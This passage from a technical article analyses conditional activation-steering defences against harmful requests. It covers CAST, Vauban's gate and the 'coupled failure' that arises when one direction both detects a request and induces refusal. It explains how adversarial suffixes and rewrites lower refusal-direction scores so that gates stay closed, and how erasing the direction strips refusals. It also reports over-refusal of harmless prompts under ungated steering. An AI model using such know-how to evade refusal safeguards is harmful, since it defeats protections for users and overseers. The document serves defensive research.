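# Coupled failure in conditional refusal steering: when one activation direction both triggers and supplies the refusal

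## How conditional refusal steering works

Conditional refusal steering is a way to make a language model refuse harmful requests without retraining it. While the model processes a prompt, added code checks its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. If they resemble those that harmful prompts produce, the code adds a fixed vector to them, which makes the model refuse. Otherwise, the code does nothing and the model answers as usual.

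The defence has a detector and an intervention. Each relies on a direction in activation space, and a builder can use the same direction for both. Sharing a direction could lead to coupled failure, in which one change to the input lowers the activation along that direction, causing the detector to miss the input and also working against the refusal. How serious this risk is depends on exactly what the detector measures and what the intervention adds.

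### Directions and scores

A transformer (the architecture of nearly all current chat models) turns each token of a text, a word or part of a word, into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a token's vector and adds something to it. The running sum is the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, has 32 layers, and its residual stream at each token is a list of 4,096 numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the additions within one layer as two steps:

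x̃ = x + attention(x and the tokens before it)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network, works on one token at a time. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a vector inserted at one layer stays in the input to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

A direction is a unit vector u in activation space, and the score of an activation h on that direction is the projection u·h. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions, so that the score on a concept's direction shows how strongly the concept is present.

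The standard recipe for finding a direction is the difference of means. Run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in some property, average the activations of each set, and subtract. Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

They computed such a vector at every layer for each template token between the user's instruction and the model's reply. Then they used another 32 prompts of each kind to pick the vector r that best stopped refusals when removed from the activations and caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model little. They found such a vector in all 13 open chat models they tried, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and called it the refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that a single direction fully explains refusal, though it finds its directions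 by the same method.

### What happens if the vector is always on

Activation addition is the simplest way to use such a vector. At a chosen layer, replace each activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the refusal vector and α, the steering strength, is a number that the builder tunes. Write v̂ for the unit vector along v. The score on that direction then becomes

v̂·h′ = v̂·h + α‖v‖

The added term α‖v‖ does not depend on h, so a request for a poem gets the same shift as a request for malware. If v is the difference of means and α is 1, the shift moves the average harmless activation onto the average harmful one, because μ(harmless) + μ(harmful) − μ(harmless) = μ(harmful). From that layer onwards, the model is then working, on average, with the activations of a harmful prompt.

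Arditi and colleagues tried this on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests, and the models refused them. Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

Attention computes how much each token draws on each other token (the attention scores) and what content is copied between them (the values). In *What Drives Representation Steering*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered three models while freezing all attention scores at their unsteered levels, and the steering lost only 8.83% of its performance. So the refusal vector works mostly by changing the copied content and hardly at all by changing which tokens the model attends to. This may be part of the reason it acts on nearly any prompt.

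α must be large enough to have an effect but not so large that the model's text becomes incoherent, and the right value varies widely between models. In *PatchBench*, a benchmark for repairs of this kind, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) settled on 0.25 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 550 for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

### The gate in CAST

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, put a switch in front of the addition. Lee and colleagues presented the method, CAST for short, at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, and it has become the usual baseline for conditional steering. It uses a condition vector c, which the code compares with the activation, and a refusal vector v (their "behavior vector"), which the code adds. The formula is

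h′ = h + f(cos(h, p)) · α · v

Here p is the projection of h onto c, and cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors. The gate f is a step function with a threshold θ:

f(s) = 1 if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

On some models the inequality runs the other way, and the gate opens when s < θ.

IBM's *CAST*, the current public code, carries this out as follows.

1. The model processes the prompt. At a chosen layer, the code averages the activations of all prompt tokens into a single vector h.
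2. The code projects h onto c and computes the cosine between h and the projection.
3. It compares the cosine with θ and stores the answer, yes or no.
4. If the answer is yes, the code adds αv at a set of later layers, and goes on adding it for every token the model generates. If the answer is no, the model runs unsteered to the end of the reply.

The comparison of h with its own projection looks roundabout, and a short calculation shows what it amounts to. Write ĉ for the unit vector along c. The projection is p = (ĉ·h)ĉ, and its length is |ĉ·h|. The dot product of h with p is (ĉ·h)². Therefore

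cos(h, p) = (ĉ·h)² / (‖h‖ · |ĉ·h|) = |ĉ·h| / ‖h‖ = |cos(h, c)|

The gate thus compares θ with the absolute cosine between the activation h and the condition vector c. Unlike a plain score, the absolute cosine ignores sign, so the gate treats cosines of −0.3 and +0.3 the same. It also divides by the length of h, so it can fall when h grows in other directions, even if the component of h along c stays the same.

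In practice, Lee and colleagues apply tanh, which squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1, to each entry of p before taking the cosine. Tanh barely changes small entries, so the result above still nearly holds when the entries are small. It flattens large entries, which tilts the vector away from c, and the result is then only a rough approximation.

The margin between requests that open the gate and those that don't can be very small. In *CAST*, a public demonstration of the code, Lee, Padhi and colleagues set up a gate for legal questions on Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter chat model built on Llama 3. The gate opens when the similarity falls below 0.038. Four legal questions scored between 0.0296 and 0.0352, and four everyday requests, such as one for a short story about a dog, scored between 0.0394 and 0.0416. The gate classified all eight correctly, but the dog story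 was less than 0.002 above the threshold.

Step 3 happens once per prompt. Lee and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the condition concerns the prompt, and it also saves computation. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which rebuilt CAST as a baseline from the official code, kept the check in the same place. Because the check isn't repeated, nothing the model writes can open the gate later. If the check misses a harmful prompt, the model will refuse only if it would have done so without steering.

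### Two vectors from two contrasts

Lee and colleagues extract c and v with the same mathematics but from different data, so the two vectors represent different things.

The refusal vector was built from 100 harmless Alpaca instructions and 100 pairs of reply openings, each pair containing one that refuses ("Sorry I can't") and one that complies ("Sure! Let me"). Combining every instruction with every pair gives 10,000 contrasts, and activations were recorded over the reply opening only. Canesse and colleagues point out that a direction from such pairs mainly captures the difference between refusing and complying, because the instruction is the same on both sides of each contrast.

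Lee and colleagues computed the condition vector c by contrasting whole prompts, without replies. Mixtral 8x7B, another language model, wrote 90 harmful prompts for each of the 45 harm categories in Sorry-Bench, a public benchmark of unsafe requests, or 4,050 in total. Lee and colleagues paired each one with a random Alpaca instruction and averaged the activations over all tokens of the prompt. This contrast is much less controlled. A request for an insult and a request for a fact about geography differ in harmfulness, but also in topic, phrasing and perhaps length, and c may pick up any of these differences. Lee and colleagues mention length as a possible bias of averaging over all tokens.

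Lee and colleagues extract the direction the same way from either dataset. They subtract the mean of the two classes from the activations and take the first principal component, the direction along which the centred activations vary most. When the gap between the classes is the largest source of variation, this direction is close to the difference of means. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, since a vector and its negative fit the data equally well. This doesn't matter for c, because the absolute cosine discards the sign, but reversing the sign of v makes it remove refusals, and Lee and colleagues also use it that way.

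A grid search then tries out layers, thresholds and both directions of the inequality, and keeps the combination that best separates the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones. On Hermes 2 Pro the search chose "below 0.048" for harmful prompts, so they align less with the harmfulness condition vector than harmless prompts do. This can happen even if the vector is correct, because the extraction measures activations from the midpoint between the classes, while the gate measures them from zero. For example, if harmless prompts have a cosine of −0.06 with c and harmful prompts −0.04, the harmful prompts lie further towards the positive end, as they should, but their absolute cosine is smaller. This explanation is a guess for Hermes 2 Pro, but the example shows that the number in the gate does not simply measure harmfulness.

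As published, CAST uses separate directions to trigger and supply the refusal. But Arditi and colleagues derive their refusal direction by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, the same kind of contrast CAST uses for its *condition* vector. Someone who computes the condition vector c with CAST's method and the refusal vector v with the Arditi method could unintentionally end up with vectors that point in nearly the same direction. How much the vectors differ depends on the layers and tokens used, and on whether the model represents harmfulness separately from refusal.

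### How well the gate works on plain prompts

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts, then of harmless prompts, that each model refused.

| Model | Unsteered | Ungated steering | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.33 / 1.00 | 98.00 / 91.80 | 83.33 / 2.40 |
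| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.78 / 2.40 | 99.11 / 98.60 | 83.33 / 3.00 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.78 / 0.20 | 99.33 / 94.80 | 88.22 / 6.80 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.78 / 0.00 | 100.00 / 96.40 | 90.67 / 2.20 |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46.22 / 0.60 | 77.11 / 46.00 | 69.78 / 1.80 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.11 / 5.20 | 93.33 / 89.60 | 86.22 / 6.00 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.67 / 3.00 | 84.44 / 80.60 | 86.67 / 3.20 |

The method worked best on Hermes 2 Pro. Ungated steering made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. Adding the gate brought refusals of harmless prompts back down to 2.40% and kept most of the increase in refusals of harmful ones. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B, a safety-trained model, refused 76.2% of the same harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones.

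On Hermes 2 Pro, ungated steering produced refusals on 441 of the 450 harmful prompts, and gated steering on 375. A gated model gives either its steered reply or its unsteered one. So, if the same prompt always yields the same reply, the gate failed to trigger steering on at least 66 undisguised harmful prompts, about one in seven.

NeuralDaredevil's developers had removed its refusals with a weight edit that follows Arditi and colleagues, and then trained it further. Steering restored refusal almost completely, so it evidently works even on a model that does not already tend to refuse.

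Qwen 1.5 32B gained only six percentage points because it already refused four in five harmful prompts. Oddly, the gated model refused more harmful prompts than the ungated one, 390 against 380. By the same reasoning as before, the refusal vector must have turned at least ten refusals that the model gave without steering into something else, perhaps text too garbled to register as a refusal.

The figures in the harmful column may overstate how well the method works. Lee and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if a classifier labelled it one or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "sorry", "harm", "illegal" and "consequences". A reply that described a crime in full and added that it is illegal would count as a refusal. The test prompts also closely resemble the training prompts, because Mixtral generated the training prompts as variations on Sorry-Bench questions and the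 harmless prompts in both sets come from Alpaca.

The larger limit is that all 450 harmful prompts were plain requests, with no jailbreaks (prompts reworked to get past a model's refusals). The test shows that the gate can distinguish open requests for something harmful from everyday instructions, but it didn't cover inputs designed to lower the score on c. The models are also old, all from 2023 and 2024, and all are small except the 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

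### What has followed since 2025

Canesse and colleagues reimplemented both ungated steering and CAST on newer open models and gave them a harder test. For each model, they collected 50 prompts on which it had given harmful help. For each prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten benign prompts that share either its sentence structure or its alarming words. A good gate should trigger steering on the harmful variants but not on the benign prompts.

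On Gemma 3 4B, the unsteered model refused 18.2% of the harmful set. Ungated steering raised this to 87.1%, but the model then answered only 28.4% of the benign neighbours, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. With the gate, it refused 58.5% of the harmful set and answered 76.8% of the neighbours. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gated model refused 81.5% and answered 70.8%. Even with the gate, then, Gemma turned away about 23% of the neighbours and Llama about 29%, so the 2 to 7% that Lee and colleagues measured on Alpaca prompts is a best case. On Llama 4 Scout, the largest model in the test, the gate reduced refusals of the harmful set from 62.5% to 44.6% and barely changed the share of neighbours answered, which was 94.5% without the gate and 94.6% with it.

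The gate clearly helped preserve general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ungated steering lowered four of these models' scores by 6 to 22 percentage points, while CAST lowered them by at most 3.44.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested CAST against three classes of jailbreak: prefix attacks, role-play and fictional framing. The judge scored every attack as a success, mostly because it counted broken output as compliance. When the gate opened on a harmful prompt, the added vector reduced the model's output to repetitive text. The 100% success rate therefore reflects the strength of the added vector and the judge's scoring more than whether jailbreaks get past the condition vector.

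Other work has changed the gate. *GAPS* (2026) replaces the single yes-or-no switch with a separate gate for each number in the activation, and rechecks these gates as the model writes. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) compares CAST with several conditional methods, including a variant of Angular Steering. Angular Steering rotates the activation within a plane, whereas CAST adds a vector to it. The variant has no separate condition vector. It rotates only activations that already point towards the target direction, so the same direction both triggers the steering and guides it.

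## The argument for coupled failure, premise by premise

The argument that a shared direction, here called r, leads to coupled failure has four premises:

1. The gate opens only when the prompt's score on r is high enough.
2. The steering makes the model refuse by adding r.
3. The model's own refusal also depends on r.
4. An input can lower the score on r while still asking for the same thing.

Suppose someone rewrites a harmful prompt so that it scores low on r. The gate stays closed, so the code adds nothing. The model then has only its own refusal, which the low score has also weakened, so it answers.

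Premises 1 and 2 describe how the defence works, so the builder's design choices determine whether they are true. Premise 3 is about the model, and premise 4 is about how inputs can affect it.

### The gate opens on a high score

Lee and colleagues' published version of CAST fits premise 1 poorly. Its gate uses the prompt's absolute cosine with a separate condition vector c, and on Hermes 2 Pro it opens when this value is below 0.048. A rewrite that shrank the prompt's component along c towards zero would also shrink the absolute cosine, so the gate would stay open. To close the gate, the rewrite would have to raise the absolute cosine.

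The premise can still be nearly true of a gate that uses a separate condition vector, if that vector points almost the same way as r. Write ĉ and r̂ for the unit vectors. If a rewrite moves the activation h down by an amount Δ along r̂ and changes nothing else, the score on c becomes

ĉ·(h − Δr̂) = ĉ·h − Δ(ĉ·r̂)

The condition score falls by 90% of Δ when the cosine between the two vectors is 0.9, and doesn't change when the cosine is 0. Real rewrites rarely change an activation along only one direction, so a low cosine doesn't guarantee safety. But a cosine near 1 means that the defence in practice has a shared direction, even if the code stores two vectors.

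A builder can compute this cosine in a few lines of code, provided both vectors come from the same layer. Lee and colleagues extract a different vector at every layer. On Hermes 2 Pro they check the condition at layer 7, so the relevant cosine is between c and r at that layer.

### How one vector ends up doing both jobs

Some designs, such as the conditional variant of Angular Steering, deliberately use the same direction to trigger and to produce the refusal. More often, designers probably reuse the direction because it is simpler. The difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts separates the two groups, and adding it to the activations causes refusal, so there is no obvious reason to compute a second vector.

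Vauban, an open-source toolkit for measuring, removing and reinforcing refusal directions, works this way by default. According to Vauban's *Refusal Direction*, the software takes the difference of means d between harmful and harmless prompts at each layer, using last-token activations, and scales it to a unit vector d̂. The software then selects the layer with the largest gap between the two groups' average scores:

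gap = μ(harmful)·d̂ − μ(harmless)·d̂ = d·d̂ = ‖d‖

So the gap is the length of the difference vector, and by default Vauban selects the layer where the two groups lie furthest apart. This tests how well the vector detects, but Vauban then uses the same vector to steer. Arditi and colleagues instead chose their vector by how refusals changed when they added and removed it.

Vauban's *Defend Your Model* gives the rule for the gate:

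h′ = h + αd if h·d(detect) > τ, and h′ = h otherwise

Vauban's *Configuration Reference* lists a separate detecting direction as an optional setting with no default value. If the user leaves it out, the gate measures the same direction that the code adds, with a threshold of 0 and a strength of 1. This gate meets premise 1 exactly, because it uses a signed score and opens only above the threshold.

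In Vauban's documentation, *Steering* cites the paper by Lee and colleagues and describes standard CAST as using the same direction for detection and steering. *Part 8 — Model Diffing and Enhanced Defense* repeats the description, and both credit AdaSteer, another steering method, with the split into two directions. This is a mistake, because Lee and colleagues describe CAST on their conference poster as using two steering vectors, and IBM's reference for its implementation likewise separates detecting the condition from modifying behaviour.

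The two gates also differ in when and where they check. CAST checks the prompt once, at a chosen layer. Vauban's version checks again at every token the model generates and, by default, at every layer. A prompt therefore escapes Vauban's gate completely only if the score on r stays at or below the threshold at every check. The repeated check could also catch a prompt that passed at first, if the score rises once the model starts writing something harmful. So a jailbreak that gets past Vauban's gate is not evidence against published CAST, nor do the refusal rates that Lee and colleagues measured support Vauban's gate.

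*Refusal Direction* also interprets the score, taking a large positive value to mean that the model is about to refuse and a negative value to mean that it is about to comply. If this is right, a shared gate adds refusal to prompts the model was going to refuse anyway and leaves alone the ones it was going to answer. The builder wants harmless prompts left alone, but the gate would also leave alone a harmful prompt with a low score, which the builder wants refused. *Steering* has a table of score zones that counts everything below the lowest threshold as normal compliance, so this prompt would land in the same zone as a request for a recipe.

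### The steering adds r

Premise 2 is true whenever the builder uses r as the refusal vector, since adding r makes models refuse even harmless requests.

Lee and colleagues build their refusal vector from reply openings that refuse or comply. Steering with a vector v built this way raises the score on r by α(v·r̂), which could be large or small. The vector might cause refusal mostly by other means, such as making an apologetic opening more likely, and then premise 2 would be false even though the steering worked.

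The sign of the coefficient can have opposite effects in different implementations. In *Steering*, a positive coefficient strengthens refusal. But in a small experiment that Vauban published, with four prompts per setting, a coefficient of 1 lowered the average score on the measured direction from 1.78 to −0.92, and a coefficient of −1 raised it from 2.67 to 6.63. Refusals rose from one prompt in four to two in four at −1 and did not change at 1. Four prompts are too few to conclude anything about refusal rates, but the score clearly moved in the opposite direction to the convention in *Steering*. Anyone using such software as a defence should measure the score before and after the addition to check that the code isn't weakening refusal.

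### The model's own refusal depends on r

*Refusal Direction* contains a claim that would refute premise 3 if true, namely that the direction does not cause refusal and only reflects a decision the model has already made or is making. In that case, the model would go on refusing as before even with the direction erased.

Arditi and colleagues did erase it. They replaced every activation x, at all layers and all tokens, with

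x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

Erasing r sets the activation's score on r to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. With r erased, the models refused less often when given 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and they produced unsafe replies. Since adding r causes refusals and erasing it prevents them, r must be part of the cause. As the documentation explains, the model's weights produce the signal, so r is an intermediate step, and changing it changes the result.

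Refusal depends on r more in some models than in others. Arditi and colleagues also built the erasure into the weights, which has the same effect, and tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench. They used a classifier to count the replies that bypassed refusal. They ran each model once with its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and once without it.

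| Model with r erased | With system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

For the Qwen models, premise 3 is well supported in both columns. For the Llama 2 models, it holds only without a system prompt. With the prompt, the largest Llama 2 model gave a successful harmful reply to fewer than one request in twenty even after r was removed, so something other than r was preventing those replies. Arditi and colleagues investigated this and suspect that the wording of the system prompt is only part of the explanation.

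So premise 3 is best treated as a matter of degree. If a model's refusal depends partly on something other than r, a low score on r weakens the refusal less, and the model loses less of its protection when the gate closes. The evidence also comes from open models released in 2024 or earlier, and Arditi and colleagues warn that it may not apply to larger or proprietary models. They also leave open what r represents. It could represent a concept that leads to refusal, such as harm or danger, which would change what an attacker has to hide.

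### An input can lower the score

Premise 4 is the only premise about attacks, so studying the defence alone cannot establish it. Arditi and colleagues offer initial evidence from one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B. The suffix lowered the values of harmful prompts on r to about the level of harmless ones, while random suffixes of the same length did not.

That comparison has the right form, because it shows that adding text doesn't lower the score by itself. To support premise 4 as the argument uses it, an experiment would also have to measure the score where the gate measures it. Arditi and colleagues measured the score at the last token, whereas CAST averages the activations over the whole prompt, so the two results can differ. If only the last token's score falls from 8 to 1 in a 50-token prompt, the average falls by 7/50, or 0.14. The model's own refusal might then collapse while the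 gate's score barely changes.

The fall must also be large enough to cross the gate's threshold. A drop from 8 to 7 does not defeat a gate that opens at 4. The rewritten prompt must still elicit the harmful help it requests. A request too garbled for the model to interpret may score low on r, but the reply would be useless to an attacker, so this shouldn't count as a failure of the defence. Finally, the result should hold for several classes of jailbreak and several models, because a defence has to deal with more than one suffix.

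### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A harmful prompt in its plain form scores 8 on r, and a harmless prompt scores 1. Without steering, the model refuses at scores of 6 or higher. The gate opens at scores of 4 or higher, and steering then adds 5 to the score.

The builder needs the gate because, without it, steering would raise the harmless prompt's score from 1 to 6 and the model would refuse it. An attacker then rewrites the harmful prompt, which lowers its score from 8 to s.

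With the shared gate, a rewritten prompt that scores 5 falls below the level at which the model refuses by itself but still opens the gate. Steering then raises the score to 10, and the model refuses. A prompt that scores 3 leaves the gate closed, so its score stays at 3 and the model answers. Steering therefore turns answers into refusals only for scores from 4 up to 6.

Suppose next that the builder uses a **separate gate**, which measures a property that the rewrite doesn't change, so the gate stays open. The steering then adds 5 whatever the score on r. The model refuses if s + 5 is at least 6, so the steering changes compliance into refusal for scores from 1 up to 6. Below 1, the gate still detects the prompt, but adding 5 is not enough. A score of 0.5, for example, rises only to 5.5. This failure is easier to repair because the gate has already detected the prompt, so the builder can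 steer harder or return a standard refusal message.

A third design has **no gate and adds an amount equal to the score**. For a score of s, the total is 2s, which reaches 6 when s is 3, so the steering makes the model refuse prompts scoring from 3 up to 6 that it would otherwise answer. The harmless prompt goes from 1 to 2, and the model still answers it.

The table gives the final score and the outcome for five versions of the harmful prompt.

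| Score of the prompt | No steering | Shared gate | Separate gate, open | Addition equal to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8, refuses | 13, refuses | 13, refuses | 16, refuses |
| 5 | 5, answers | 10, refuses | 10, refuses | 10, refuses |
| 3 | 3, answers | 3, answers | 8, refuses | 6, refuses |
| 2 | 2, answers | 2, answers | 7, refuses | 4, answers |
| 0 | 0, answers | 0, answers | 5, answers | 0, answers |

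For other numbers, let R be the score from which the model refuses by itself, θ the threshold of the gate and A the amount the steering adds. With a shared gate, the lowest score that leads to refusal is

min(R, max(θ, R − A))

which here is min(6, max(4, 1)) = 4. Once A reaches 2, making it larger doesn't help. A builder who responds to jailbreaks by steering ten times as hard will still lose every harmful prompt below 4, because the stronger vector never gets switched on. Lowering θ does help, but it brings the gate closer to the harmless prompts at 1. And if θ is 6 or more, the gate opens only for prompts that the model already refuses, so the defence adds nothing.

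If the steering adds k times the score, the lowest refused score is R/(1 + k). The steering never switches off in this design, but it shrinks with the score, so the harmful prompts that need the most steering get the least. *Part 8* describes a similar tiered design, with example strengths of 0.5 for scores from 0, 1.5 for scores from 0.5 and 2.5 for scores from 1. Its stated reason is that a stronger signal needs a stronger correction, but harmful prompts with artificially low scores need a stronger correction because their signal is weak.

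Unlike the model in the example, real models don't have a sharp score at which refusal begins, and adding 5 artificially may not have the same effect as a 5 that occurs naturally.

### What has to fail for an attack to succeed

The argument is that detection and refusal rely on one direction, so one change defeats both, and the builder should therefore use two directions. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a closed gate stops the refusal vector from being added, whatever its direction. If the builder in the example kept r for detection but added an unrelated vector that also causes refusal, every harmful prompt scoring below 4 would still get through, because the gate would still be closed.

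Steering works only when the gate and the refusal vector both work, so failing on the same inputs is no worse than failing on different ones, and can be better. Suppose the gate misses 20% of attacks and the vector is too weak for 20%. If these are the same attacks, steering fails on 20%. If the failures are independent, it fails on 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, and if they never coincide, it fails on 40%. Giving the gate and the vector separate directions just so that they fail on different inputs could therefore make steering less reliable.

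The steering and the model's own refusal, by contrast, back each other up, since an attack succeeds only if both fail. Suppose the model's own refusal fails on 40 of 100 attacks, the gate misses 20, and the vector always works once the gate opens. If the gate's 20 misses are all among those 40, 20 attacks get through. If the misses are independent of the model's failures, 0.4 × 20 = 8 get through. If the gate misses only attacks that the model refuses anyway, none get through.

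So the damage comes from the gate failing where the model's own refusal fails. Premises 1, 3 and 4 are enough to produce this without premise 2. What the steering adds matters only once the gate is open, as with the prompts below 1 that the separate gate detected but could not push far enough.

A defence with two very different vectors can still be coupled if its condition vector tracks the same thing that the model's own refusal depends on. A shared direction does little extra harm in a model that rarely refuses without steering. For example, unsteered NeuralDaredevil refused only about a quarter of the harmful prompts that Lee and colleagues tried. It has little refusal of its own to lose, so the number of prompts the gate misses matters most.

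It also changes what to measure. In both of the cases above in which attacks got through, the gate missed 20 of 100 attacks. But among the 40 attacks that beat the model's own refusal, it missed half in the coupled case and a fifth in the independent one. An evaluation that reports only the overall miss rate can't distinguish the two cases.

Lee and colleagues' results for Qwen 1.5 1.8B allow a partial check. Ungated steering produced refusals on all 450 harmful prompts, so the vector seems never to have failed. The unsteered model refused 206 and the gated model refused 408. If the same prompt always yields the same reply, then on the remaining 42 prompts the gate stayed closed and the model did not refuse on its own. Those 42 are 17% of the 244 prompts that the unsteered model answered.

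Whether 17% is a sign of coupling depends on how many of the 450 prompts the gate missed in total, which can't be worked out from these totals. If it missed only those 42, it failed only on prompts that the unsteered model didn't refuse either. If it missed about 77, the two kinds of failure look independent. Recording whether the gate opened and whether the unsteered model refused for each prompt, then counting the four combinations, would settle the question. This count would be most useful for jailbreaks, since these 450 prompts were all plain requests.

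Builders can also add backup within the detector. Lee and colleagues let several condition vectors share one gate, which opens if any condition is met. A harmful prompt then goes undetected only if every condition misses it. Here too, the backup helps less if the conditions miss the same prompts, as conditions extracted in the same way from similar data might well do.

### Common-cause failure

When backups fail through a shared weakness, reliability engineers call it common-cause failure. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), which applies the idea to software in digital control systems, defines it as the concurrent failure of two or more components through a shared cause and a coupling mechanism. In conditional steering, the components are the model's own refusal and the gated steering. The shared cause is an input that scores low on r,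 and the coupling mechanism is that both components depend on that score.

Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* points out that such failures matter because they can defeat redundancy. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists vibration, temperature and miscalibration among the typical shared causes, and warns that a classical reliability model may dangerously underestimate the risk. For example, suppose two pumps each fail on 1% of the occasions when they have to start. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops both, they fail together about 0.11% of the time, which is eleven times as often. Each pump still fails 1% of the time, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference.

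The comparison with pumps is limited because pumps fail by accident, while an attacker can search for inputs that defeat both components. A joint failure rate measured on an existing collection of jailbreaks holds for that collection, but attackers who know about the defence may succeed more often.

A defence and its backup can also fail on the same attacks less often than chance would predict. Vauban's *Defense Complementarity* reports results for 34 attack configurations against a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its version of CAST missed 29.4% of them, and a second defence, which rewrites suspicious prompts before the model sees them, missed 76.5%. If these failures were independent, 22.5% of the attacks, or between seven and eight, would have got past both defences. The actual figure was 11.8%, or four attacks.

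These are the developers' own figures for one small model, and 34 configurations from a single campaign may not be 34 independent trials. *Defend Your Model* also warns that the relative effectiveness of the defences depends heavily on the model's size. On a model with 0.8 billion parameters, the rewriting defence blocked every attack and CAST blocked none.

The result is still curious because one of the rewriting defence's detection modes also scores prompts on the refusal direction. If the campaign used that mode, two defences that score prompts on the same direction failed on largely different attacks. This could be because they act on opposite ends of the scale. CAST in Vauban acts on high scores. The rewriting defence's documentation is inconsistent. It describes high scores as suspicious but explains the automatic threshold as a way to flag unusually low ones. A defence that flags low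 scores would catch the prompts that a shared gate misses, so its design would explain the small overlap.

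## Whether models keep harmfulness and refusal apart, and which signal jailbreaks lower

A disguised harmful prompt can score low on the refusal direction either because the model represents it as harmless or because the model represents it as harmful but answers anyway. In the second case the activations still contain a harmfulness signal, so a gate that measures this signal could trigger steering even though the model's own refusal has failed. Basing the gate on something other than the refusal direction therefore helps only if models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and only against jailbreaks that leave the harmfulness signal in place.

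### One suffix on a small model

Arditi and colleagues did not try to separate harmfulness from refusal. They found that an adversarial suffix (a string appended to a prompt to prevent refusal) lowers the score on the refusal direction. They tested this only on Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest model in their study, using 128 harmful instructions with the same suffix. They list the use of one model and one suffix among their limitations.

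Attention in each layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. To see how the suffix works, they also examined the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction on harmful prompts. These heads normally draw on the instruction. With the adversarial suffix added, the heads drew mostly on the suffix instead, and their contributions to the refusal direction fell.

Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so a suffix added after a request can't change the activations at the request's own tokens. If the model represents the request as harmful there, it still does with the suffix in place. The suffix seems to stop this information from reaching the last token. Arditi and colleagues point out that their result differs from an earlier one by Zou and colleagues, who found that adversarial suffixes barely altered a representation of harmfulness. Both results could be right if the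 two groups measured different things.

### Two tokens that sort prompts differently

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that harmfulness and refusal are two signals, strongest at different tokens. They recorded activations in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. Activations at both tokens can depend on the whole instruction.

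They suspected that refusal takes shape at the template tokens because removing the template's closing tokens weakened it. On AdvBench, a public set of plainly harmful requests, refusals fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. But removing those tokens also gives the model an unfamiliar format, which could itself weaken refusal.

Ordinary prompts can't show which property an activation tracks, because models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested the exceptions, which are harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses, such as a question about how to "sever" one's employment. At each layer they computed the mean activation of refused harmful prompts and of accepted harmless prompts, and gave each exception the score

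s(h) = cos(h, μ(refused harmful)) − cos(h, μ(accepted harmless))

A positive score means that the activation h lies closer to the refused harmful prompts. The exceptions fell on opposite sides at the two tokens:

| Exception | At the last instruction token | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Closer to refused harmful prompts | Closer to accepted harmless prompts |
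| Harmless, but the model refuses | Closer to accepted harmless prompts | Closer to refused harmful prompts |

Activations at the end of the instruction group mainly by harmfulness, and those at the end of the template group mainly by whether the model will refuse. The grouping by harmfulness appeared across the layers of all three models. The grouping by refusal appeared early in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighbouring tokens, but only activations at the last instruction token grouped both accepted harmful instructions and refused harmless ones by harmfulness in every model.

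The comparison is weaker for harmful prompts, because Zhao and colleagues seem to have collected the answered ones separately for each token. With the template, the models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so the researchers added prompts from Sorry-Bench. Without the closing tokens, answered prompts were easy to find. The difference in prompts could therefore explain some of the reversal in the first row of the table. The second row is less vulnerable because the refused harmless prompts all came from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that contain alarming words.

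### Directions that push an answer opposite ways

The clustering shows what the activations correlate with. To test causes, Zhao and colleagues took a difference of means at each token:

v(harmfulness) = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless), at the last instruction token

v(refusal) = μ(refused) − μ(accepted), at the last template token

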